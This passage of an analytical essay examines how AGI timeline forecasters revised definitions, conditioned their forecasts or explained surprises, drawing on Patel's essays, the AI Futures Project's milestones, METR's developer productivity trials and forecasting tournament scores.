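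This definition is demanding and has a date attached, so Amodei did not make the forecast safe by lowering the standard. It still leaves room for argument, because there is no Nobel Prize in computer science, mathematics or engineering and someone has to choose the equivalent. A supporter could point to the mathematical proofs of 2026, while a critic could ask for comparable work in most other subjects. Anthropic could settle this by naming the disciplines and the judges before the period ends.

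Commercial rights can also depend on what counts as AGI. Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products was to last until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the two companies agreed in October 2025 that a panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. OpenAI can therefore no longer judge its own claim, but the panel still needs a definition of AGI.

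### Patel's defence of moving the goalposts

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), Dwarkesh Patel openly defended changing the definition. He conceded that AI optimists are often right to accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, but argued that some movement is justified.

Patel wrote that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. Researchers had since produced general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, which he and others had thought would be sufficient for AGI. But he now defined AGI as AI that could automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and AI was nowhere near that. If AI could do that work, he argued, companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for it. He concluded that his "previous definition of AGI was too narrow" and that there was more to intelligence and to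 work than he had realised.

Patel's logic is sound. If certain abilities were supposed to be enough to automate most jobs, and AI has them but can't do the jobs, then the abilities were not enough. Patel also admits the error, which most people who move goalposts don't. His definition was a theory about which abilities would produce the result he cared about. Had he defined AGI by jobs in 2020, he could have revised the theory without changing the target.

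He also expected to do it again. He predicted that by 2030 AI would have made significant progress on continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) and that AI companies would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars. He would then be saying, "We’ve made a lot of progress, but we’re not at AGI yet", and naming other abilities that AI still lacked.

This is a reasonable inference from the record, even though it sounds like an excuse prepared in advance. Laplace's rule of succession roughly estimates a probability from a few trials as (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2). Three supposedly sufficient abilities had turned out not to be sufficient, so the chance that a fourth would be is (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 20%. Patel's date for AGI, "the next decade or two", already allowed for obstacles he couldn't yet name, so he wasn't putting off a revision he should have made earlier.

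AI companies earning trillions of dollars by 2030 would have counted against Patel. In the same month, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would pass $1 trillion in the autumn of 2028 and reach about $5.7 trillion by the end of 2029. So Patel was predicting that growth would slow, which anyone could check.

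However, revenue is a poor measure of ability if AI is cheap. An AI that did $20 trillion worth of work for 2% of the wages would earn $400 billion, which is within the range Patel expected *without* AGI. He also expected competition between AI companies to stay fierce, which would push prices down. The share of jobs that AI can do is a better test because it doesn't depend on the price.

A bigger weakness is that little short of AGI could have changed Patel's mind. If AI gained continual learning and still couldn't do most jobs, he could add another missing ability, and then another. One claim in the essay might be proved wrong sooner. Some people with short timelines expected automated AI researchers to discover how to give AI human-like learning, but Patel found it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had worked on without success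 for most of a century.

A commenter defending the AI 2027 scenario replied under the essay that the automated researchers only had to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning was 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, AI that automated nearly all coding might compress the last 5 to 15 of those years into 1 to 3.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Eleven months later, Patel largely accepted that argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

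Patel's main reason was mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepted the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions, but replied that it had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

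He argued that this kind of skill matters even more in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method works. Many advances come from combining known ideas. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

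The reason fits the error, because in December Patel had doubted that AI without human-like learning could solve a problem that people had long failed to solve, and in 2026 AI repeatedly solved such problems in mathematics. He had also accepted the connection between AI progress in mathematics and in other fields before the most striking results. According to the description of a June episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), mathematics was showing "very concretely" what AI progress in other fields would look like.

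The comparison is still imperfect, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while checking a new training method requires training a model with it, which can take a great many chips. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses another objection, from Cindy Wu, that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. That addresses part of the objection, but it doesn't reduce the computation the experiments need.

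Patel changed his view of how AI would reach the target, and how fast. A looser definition can't explain his earlier date, because he now gives it for AI as good as the best expert in every field, which is a harder target than AI that can do 95% of knowledge work. He also hasn't claimed that AI has already reached the target. In late November he still thought AI was worse than humans at almost everything, and said of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can’t be my video editor."

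### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that it had "basically abandon[ed] the term" AGI in favour of more precise milestones. These milestones are easier to check than AGI, though in other cases a forecaster could drop a term to escape an old prediction. The definitions in the table come from Lifland and Jurkovic and from the AI Futures Project's December model.

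| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Use in the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | Using 5% of the company's computing power, run 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer | Main coding milestone from April 2025 |
| Automated Coder (AC) | Using 5% of the computing power, do as much coding alone as the company's human coders would without AI | Main coding milestone from December 2025 |
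| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Fully automate AI research, with judgment about experiments that matches the best human researcher's | Main milestone of the November 2026 update |
| TED-AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The project's meaning of AGI |

Replacing the Superhuman Coder with the Automated Coder made the target easier. A Superhuman Coder has to match 30 times as many workers at 30 times the speed, or 900 times the output, while an Automated Coder only has to replace the existing staff. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that AI would need about seven months to get from human speed and cost to the Superhuman Coder's, with a range of 1 to 48 months. A reader who compared an old Superhuman Coder date with a new Automated Coder date would therefore understate any delay by roughly seven months.

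The project mostly avoided this problem. When it announced that its new model gave later dates, it compared the old and new models' dates for the Superhuman Coder and noted that the new milestone was weaker.

The term "Superhuman AI Researcher" is easier to misread because the project kept the name when it changed the definition. In the project's earlier work, this system had to equal the company's best researchers if they were 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. Since December 2025, it has only had to match their productivity. The project disclosed the change in a footnote, but someone who remembers the old definition could think the November 2026 forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is bolder than it is.

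TED-AI has a second definition, which differs slightly from the one in the table. In the model, TED-AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. An AI that did those jobs as well as a typical employee might meet this definition but not the one in the table. The jobs definition is close to Patel's, and its advantage is that it covers present-day jobs, so the target stays the same as AI changes what people do at work.

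Naming a milestone is useful only if both sides name the same one. Mowshowitz observes that people who talk about timelines now usually mean some form of superintelligence, which is a harder target than most definitions of AGI. Patel reports that in the November debate, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for "full automation" was 2040. These dates are 13 years apart but refer to different events, so the odds the two gave for AI surpassing every human expert before 2029, cited earlier, are a fairer comparison.

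### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also changed what its dates were conditional on. It admitted that it had never made clear whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody held AI back. Its documents had implied the first, but some authors had assumed the second. From then on, all its forecasts would be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible".

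Lifland and Jurkovic had already assumed "no government or self-imposed slowdown" in April 2025, although their overall forecast also took geopolitics into account. None of the team's median dates had passed by August 2026, so it wasn't using the condition to excuse a missed forecast. But the team edited its supplementary documents to match, so anyone scoring the older forecasts needs the older versions.

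In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Because of this condition, a later arrival would not count against the forecast if such a slowdown had occurred.

| At the end of 2027 | Nobody slowed AI down much | Somebody did |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists | The forecast was right | The forecast was right, despite the slowdown |
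| The system does not exist | The forecast was wrong | Nobody can tell |

An early arrival counts in the team's favour whether or not anyone slowed AI down, but a late one counts against it only if nobody did. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 30%, and the chance that the system arrives in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one. The overall chance of arrival in 2027 is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%, so a plain forecast that it will arrive that year has a 52% chance of failing. A forecast that it will arrive unless AI is slowed down has only a 28% chance of failing. It also has a 24% chance of never being tested, because a slowdown happens and the system doesn't arrive in 2027.

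The condition is reasonable. The warning is meant to persuade governments and companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, and they need a forecast of what will happen otherwise to make that decision. But if the warning works, the late arrival of AI will not show whether the forecast was correct.

Taken literally, the August wording would let a determined defender excuse almost any miss, because AI development never goes as fast as is technically feasible. Companies run safety tests and wait for building permits. The November wording is better, but a reader still has to decide what counts as "substantial". The team could say in advance which events would qualify, such as a law that halts the largest training runs for at least three months. It could also extend the deadline by the length of any pause, so that a six-month halt in 2027 would move the test to the middle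 of 2028 instead of cancelling it.

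## Explaining a surprise by an outside cause

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the largest new AI models were improving less than their makers had hoped. Some prominent believers in short timelines kept their tests, dates and definitions, and argued that the news mattered less than it seemed. Such an explanation can be true, and by Lakatos's standard it deserves respect if it predicts something new that then happens. It is also more credible from someone who offered it before the surprise.

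### The pretraining slowdown

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. For years, models had improved by predictable amounts as companies added data and computing power. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) described reports that OpenAI's unreleased Orion model had fallen short in internal tests. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once a leading advocate of bigger models, said the gains from pretraining had levelled off.

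Some companies denied the problem. Anthropic said it had seen no departure from the usual trends, and Sam Altman posted "there is no wall". Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, instead gave reasons not to be very surprised by a lull. GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computing power as GPT-3 and came out 33 months after it. Only 19 months had passed since GPT-4, and another 100-fold increase could take up to a million chips, more than any known cluster had. Sevilla added that models could also improve by thinking for longer, as OpenAI's o1 already did.

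The point about thinking time predates the surprise it was used to explain, since Epoch had described the possibility in a July 2023 report. The point also implied that reasoning models could keep improving even if pretraining brought smaller gains, and o3's results supported that a month after the surprise.

The industry as a whole deserves less credit. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor complained that its leaders had promised continued gains from bigger models and then abandoned that claim within weeks, on very little new information. They suspected that o1 had allowed companies to admit the problem without losing face. They also pointed out that Sutskever had reason to praise scale while OpenAI was raising money, and to play it down once he ran a startup with far less. This criticism is compatible with Sevilla's explanation. Thinking time did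 help, but an executive who had said that bigger models would be enough should still have corrected the claim publicly.

The same essay said it was premature to declare scaling dead. It predicted that longer thinking would bring rapid but uneven gains, large in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and small in writing and translation. This described the reasoning models of 2025 well.

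Sceptics explained the change of method differently. Persuasion's *Will Artificial Intelligence Hit a Wall?* presented the need for new approaches as a sign of how serious the problem was. Gary Marcus, who had warned of a wall since 2022, told Booth that AI now seemed stuck. According to Mind Matters (2024), Marcus wrote on 5 December, about two weeks before OpenAI announced o3, that the certainty of eventually being proved right had sustained him through years of ridicule.

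Marcus had some evidence at the time if by a wall he meant smaller gains from pretraining alone, but he was wrong if he meant that AI would stop improving. He had also said that he never knew exactly when the wall would come, so two more years of progress had not counted against his warning. The argument in Persuasion is even harder to test, because anyone making it can count every successful new method as further proof that the old one failed.

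Optimists can just as easily stretch their argument to fit any result. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, observes that AI companies scale up one thing until returns diminish and then find another, as they did with pretraining, then training on human feedback, then reasoning. The pattern is real, but anyone can use it to dismiss a slowdown by saying the next method is on its way. Wiblin allows that the companies might have run out of new methods for a couple of years. An optimist could make this testable by agreeing beforehand that two flat years on Epoch's index would count as a failure.

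### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Wiblin describes a story, popular mainly among journalists and academics, that GPT-5 was a massive failure and showed AI progress had more or less stopped. But on Epoch's index, GPT-5 was in the middle of the faster trend that began in 2024.

In *Is AI Slowing Down?*, Labenz and Torenberg (October 2025) discussed the possibility that GPT-5 disappointed people because they had become used to breakthroughs. Frequent releases make this more likely. If AI gains 12 points a year on some scale, a model released two years after the last one is 24 points better, while one released after four months is only 4 points better. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users had already seen much of the improvement.

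If this explanation is right, GPT-5 should look unremarkable beside the models just before it and much better than GPT-4, which fits the index. Part of the explanation was also on record before the release. In 2024, Sevilla told Booth that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had extremely high expectations and had thought AI would already be able to write a PhD thesis.

However, a forecaster who had predicted faster progress than the trend could not blame the public's expectations, and Kokotajlo didn't. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) quotes him writing on 22 August that his median had slipped to 2029 because of better models and "slightly slower than expected progress in general". That was a sensible response, because a result near the trend was mild evidence against an imminent leap but no evidence that progress had stopped.

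FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027's timelines forecast, expected delay for a different reason. In April 2025 it argued that AI companies might prioritize paying customers over automating their own research. Six months later it counted OpenAI's video app and shopping features as weak evidence for this view. It named Anthropic as the exception, but thought the company's caution made a rapid takeoff less likely there.

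The explanation came before the evidence and described most of the companies reasonably well. But a single exception can prove a forecast about the fastest company wrong. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration it found at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

### Slow adoption

By 2025 AI could do impressive things but had changed the economy little. One explanation is that organisations take a long time to put a new technology to use. Narayanan and colleagues had already written in December 2024 that product development and adoption limited AI's effects far more than its abilities did. They thought companies might need a decade or more to build products that took full advantage of existing AI. They noted that engineers had mostly settled the web's technology by the mid-1990s, but web applications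 took another one or two decades to realise its potential.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in "AI as Normal Technology", published on 15 April 2025. Cotra and Narayanan discuss one part of it in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers of self-driving cars or AI travel agents have to learn from failures under real conditions. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

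These authors predicted modest economic effects, so such effects support their view. Someone who predicted rapid economic change, and mentioned slow adoption only when the change didn't come, may have been right about what AI would be able to do but should still admit being wrong about its economic effects.

The argument can also soften bad news about AI's abilities. After the slowdown reports of late 2024, Piper answered "Maybe" in the Vox article *Is AI progress slowing down?*, but added that it mattered much less than readers thought, because existing models had yet to have most of their impact. This predicts that AI's effects should keep growing even if the models stop improving. Nobody has been able to test this cleanly, because the models have kept improving.

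In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel, who had defended some goalpost moving, calls the appeal to slow adoption "cope" for missing abilities. He borrows an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants join the economy almost at once. An AI with the same abilities should be even easier to take on, because it could read a company's files within minutes and share what it learned with every copy of itself. An employer would also know what it was getting, which is hard with a job applicant. Patel argues that if firms hire people all the time but do not hire AI, the AI must be unable to do the work.

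This is a strong reply to anyone who says that AI can already do most jobs and that employers haven't noticed. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who never said that the AI of 2025 could replace a worker. Their essay with Ströbl lists poor reliability among the causes of delay, and gives the example of a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. Patel would call that a missing ability. So part of the dispute is about whether to classify unreliability as a missing ability or as a cause of delay.

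The rest of this explanation is easier to test. If adoption is the obstacle, firms should get more out of the same AI as they reorganise around it, whereas gains should come mainly from better models if the obstacle is ability. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. The tools raised programmers' productivity at writing code by more than they raised the firms' software output. With AI agents, the delay came from code review, where colleagues check each change. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

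Both sides can cite this result as support. The bottleneck was in the firms' procedures, as the adoption argument predicts. But reviewers asked for more revisions, which suggests that some of the code wasn't good enough, as Patel would expect.

Customers bought AI quickly. Wiblin reports that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, to $30 billion. This growth doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because buying a tool is much quicker than reorganising a company around it, but it limits how much of the delay anyone can blame on reluctant customers.

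### The price of o3

People with long timelines also pointed to an outside cause when o3 did so well on ARC-AGI. They objected that OpenAI got the result only by spending absurd amounts of money. Wiblin puts the cost at $4,500 per question, for puzzles that most people find easy.

It was fair to object to o3's cost, and ARC Prize's own competition limits the hardware that entrants can use. But the cost was a reason to discount o3 as evidence about the near future only if the price would stay high. A year later OpenAI matched the performance for $11 a question, about 1/400 of the earlier price. The price had halved roughly every six weeks, and at one halving a year the same fall would have taken almost nine years.

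A person needs about 30 seconds for such a puzzle, which costs 25 cents at a wage of $30 an hour. At $11, the AI was still 44 times as expensive, down from 18,000 times at o3's original price. Prices on one well-known benchmark can also fall unusually fast because developers prepare for it. But Wiblin's broader example is Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which came within a point or two of Gemini 3 Pro on most tasks for a quarter of the price. A critic who dismissed o3 because of its cost should have withdrawn most of that objection by the end of 2025.

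The philosopher Toby Ord made a more careful argument about cost, focused on the newest abilities rather than last year's. In Wiblin's summary, AI completed longer tasks partly because developers let it think for much longer. Some agents cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a software engineer. Training the models to reason was also inefficient, because a model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether its final answer was correct. Ord estimated that this training could be as little as a millionth as efficient as pretraining. The companies did not have the chips to repeat such large increases in computing, so analysts who accepted the argument expected slower progress in 2026.

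Unlike the complaint about o3's price, this argument explained the past gains and included a forecast, which appears to have failed. Lorica reports that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, even the low end of the range is not a slowdown. Ord may have been right about the cost of the old methods but wrong to expect that nothing would make up for it. In January, Wiblin had given this possibility as his reason for not being confident in the pessimistic argument.

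### METR's trial of AI coding tools

METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools gave both camps much to explain. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The programmers had an average of five years' experience on their own projects. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long every task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed for each task.

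Earlier studies often counted lines of code or code changes, which AI can inflate without getting more work done. METR avoided this by fixing the tasks before the coin toss and measuring how long they took. When the programmers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each on average. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning, whom METR had told about the design, had predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect might have been very small, but the gap between what people believed and what happened was far more certain.

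The result fit poorly with METR's own finding that AI could complete increasingly long programming tasks. METR (2025) later explained that it had considered using the title of its main chart to emphasise only that developers overestimate the speed-up, which it thought more likely to hold elsewhere. It decided to state the slowdown too, because it had measured one and might be wrong about which lesson mattered. Many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly, so they were openly reporting a result that did not suit their views.

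### How each side explained the slowdown

People who had expected a speed-up offered several explanations. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Willison took up the idea that the programmers had too little practice with AI tools. Another developer, in a post also using that title, wrote that the result contradicted a month of personal experience, and pointed to the small sample and the unusual setting. Becker and colleagues had examined 21 possible causes, and the table gives their evidence on some of them.

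| Possible cause | Evidence from the trial |
|---|---|
| The AI models were out of date | Unlikely: most programmers used leading models of the time |
| The code editor was unfamiliar | Unlikely: those who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower |
| The programmers lacked practice | Unclear: those who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount |
| They knew their own code too well to need help | Likely: they slowed down more on tasks they knew better |
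| The AI was unreliable | Likely: they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions |

Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, was surprised by the slowdown too, but praised the trial for using up-to-date tools. The programmers' lack of practice with AI tools was also a poor excuse for the experts' wrong forecasts, because METR had told the experts how many of the programmers had used such tools before. The programmers' familiarity with their code was a better explanation, because it had support within the trial and predicted that AI would help more on small new projects or unfamiliar code. But Becker and colleagues warned that they had too little data to be confident about any single cause.

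Some sceptics drew conclusions that the trial could not support. *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, a post on a Bucknell University website, expressed hope that technology executives would read the paper and called them "out of touch with reality". But a trial of 16 experts working on code they knew well could not show that AI was useless to other programmers, or that it would stay useless. The paper acknowledged this and said there was a real possibility that future models would speed up developers in the same setting. The trial did give good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, and it suggested that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness in practice. Lifland gave the trial about the right weight when he cited it as one of several reasons for adding two years to his median.

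### The follow-up and its missing tasks

If better models were all that was missing, a later trial should have found a speed-up. METR began one in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and said they were unreliable.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
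|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same programmers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimates moved in the direction the enthusiasts had predicted, but both of the later intervals include zero. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with the restriction.

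Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change the result a lot. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 60% on the other two. The average saving is 16%. If the programmer keeps those two out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%.

This is another explanation for a result that some people found disappointing, so it should meet the same standard as the others, and it does fairly well. The 2025 paper had already listed the possibility that heavy users of AI would be less likely to take part, though with no clear evidence either way. The explanation also implies that METR would find larger time savings in a shorter, better-paid experiment, because fewer people would avoid working without AI. METR listed such an experiment among its plans.

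Enthusiasts soon overstated the new figures. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) describes posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. That number came from only ten programmers, and METR had called the data a very weak guide to the size of the effect. Anyone who dismissed the first trial because it had only 16 participants could not fairly rely on ten of them a few months later. A sceptic who still quotes the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI ignores the only later trial of the same people.

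Asking programmers directly avoids the problem of missing tasks, but they may again misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how much people had overestimated the benefit in 2025.

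METR has since tried a design in which participants can't choose their tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had an AI, so nobody had to agree to work without one. The pilot therefore measures how much better one model was than another on a single task, but not how much either would help compared with no AI.

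## What scored forecasts show about each side's errors

Excuses made after a surprise are hard to judge, partly because people misremember what they expected. Some people avoided this problem by writing down numerical forecasts in advance, which anyone could compare with the results. They include superforecasters, AI experts, enthusiasts with short timelines, and a few well-known individuals in both camps.

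### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, notes that participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later.

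By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three were about how well AI would score on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, which test competition mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts. A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome, based on figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

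| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The last column gives likelihood ratios in favour of the experts. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be very strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But the same advances in language models raised all four scores, so the later results add little to the first, and the combined ratio is probably much closer to 2.5 than to 65. The group of AI experts was also small, and only five to nine of them answered the tournament's questions about when AGI would arrive.

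Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, perhaps partly because expecting fast progress made forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate elsewhere. Climate experts predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide removed from the air, the experts' median forecast was 60 times the true figure and the superforecasters' was 32 times. In both AI and climate, the experts expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. The AI experts' greater accuracy about AI might therefore reflect a general optimism among specialists as much as any special insight.

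Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster can therefore score well overall by expecting little change and still be badly wrong about the one field that changed a lot.

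The more accurate forecasters did not share a view of the long run that everyone else could adopt. The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. Neither the superforecasters' poor results on AI benchmarks nor their good results elsewhere, therefore, show whether they were right about those risks.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters thought 1% likely and AI experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts. If he doesn't, it will be 99 ÷ 91, or about 1.09, in favour of the superforecasters, which is hardly worth updating on.

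### How far superforecasters have moved

Superforecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2022. In that year's tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In the survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters' median forecasts were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, an arrival date of 2047. Together, these medians imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, which is roughly double the earlier figure and for a slightly earlier date.

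The comparison is rough because the panels and the questions differed. In 2026, AGI meant a system that most of the panel agreed could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Even in 2022, forecasts depended heavily on the question's wording. When the institute surveyed the superforecasters just after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that *by 2070* there would be AI that could fully and cheaply replace human labour, or transform the economy as much. The change looks far larger when measured from that figure.

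A cleaner measure comes from a question the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, in the summer of 2025 and nine months later. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

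After learning that they had been too cautious, superforecasters appropriately raised their expectations of AI progress, and on some questions they came to expect faster progress than experts did. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported that the two groups seldom differed, and that experts tended to expect more progress when they did. By the following spring, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

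Superforecasters may still not have raised their forecasts enough. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the long-run trend but is much longer than the four months of 2024 and 2025. At four months per doubling, the forecast would have been about 6.5 hours.

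Experts made a similar mistake about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. AI solved one within a year of the paper's publication. An expert who gave 60% can say they rated the event more likely than not, but should also count its timing as a considerable surprise.

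### The survey of forecasts for 2025

The people in these panels mostly had long timelines. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran a forecasting survey for 2025 whose respondents had shorter ones. The 421 respondents came mainly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025, as reported by Epoch AI.

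| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
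| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, though the nearly perfect one for FrontierMath involved some luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median made after it was about 10% too high, so the errors partly cancelled when the organisers combined the answers.

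The largest error was in the revenue forecast. Part of it came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on an old number for OpenAI, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The wrong starting figure therefore explains roughly half of the error in percentage terms, and the rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold instead of 3.4-fold.

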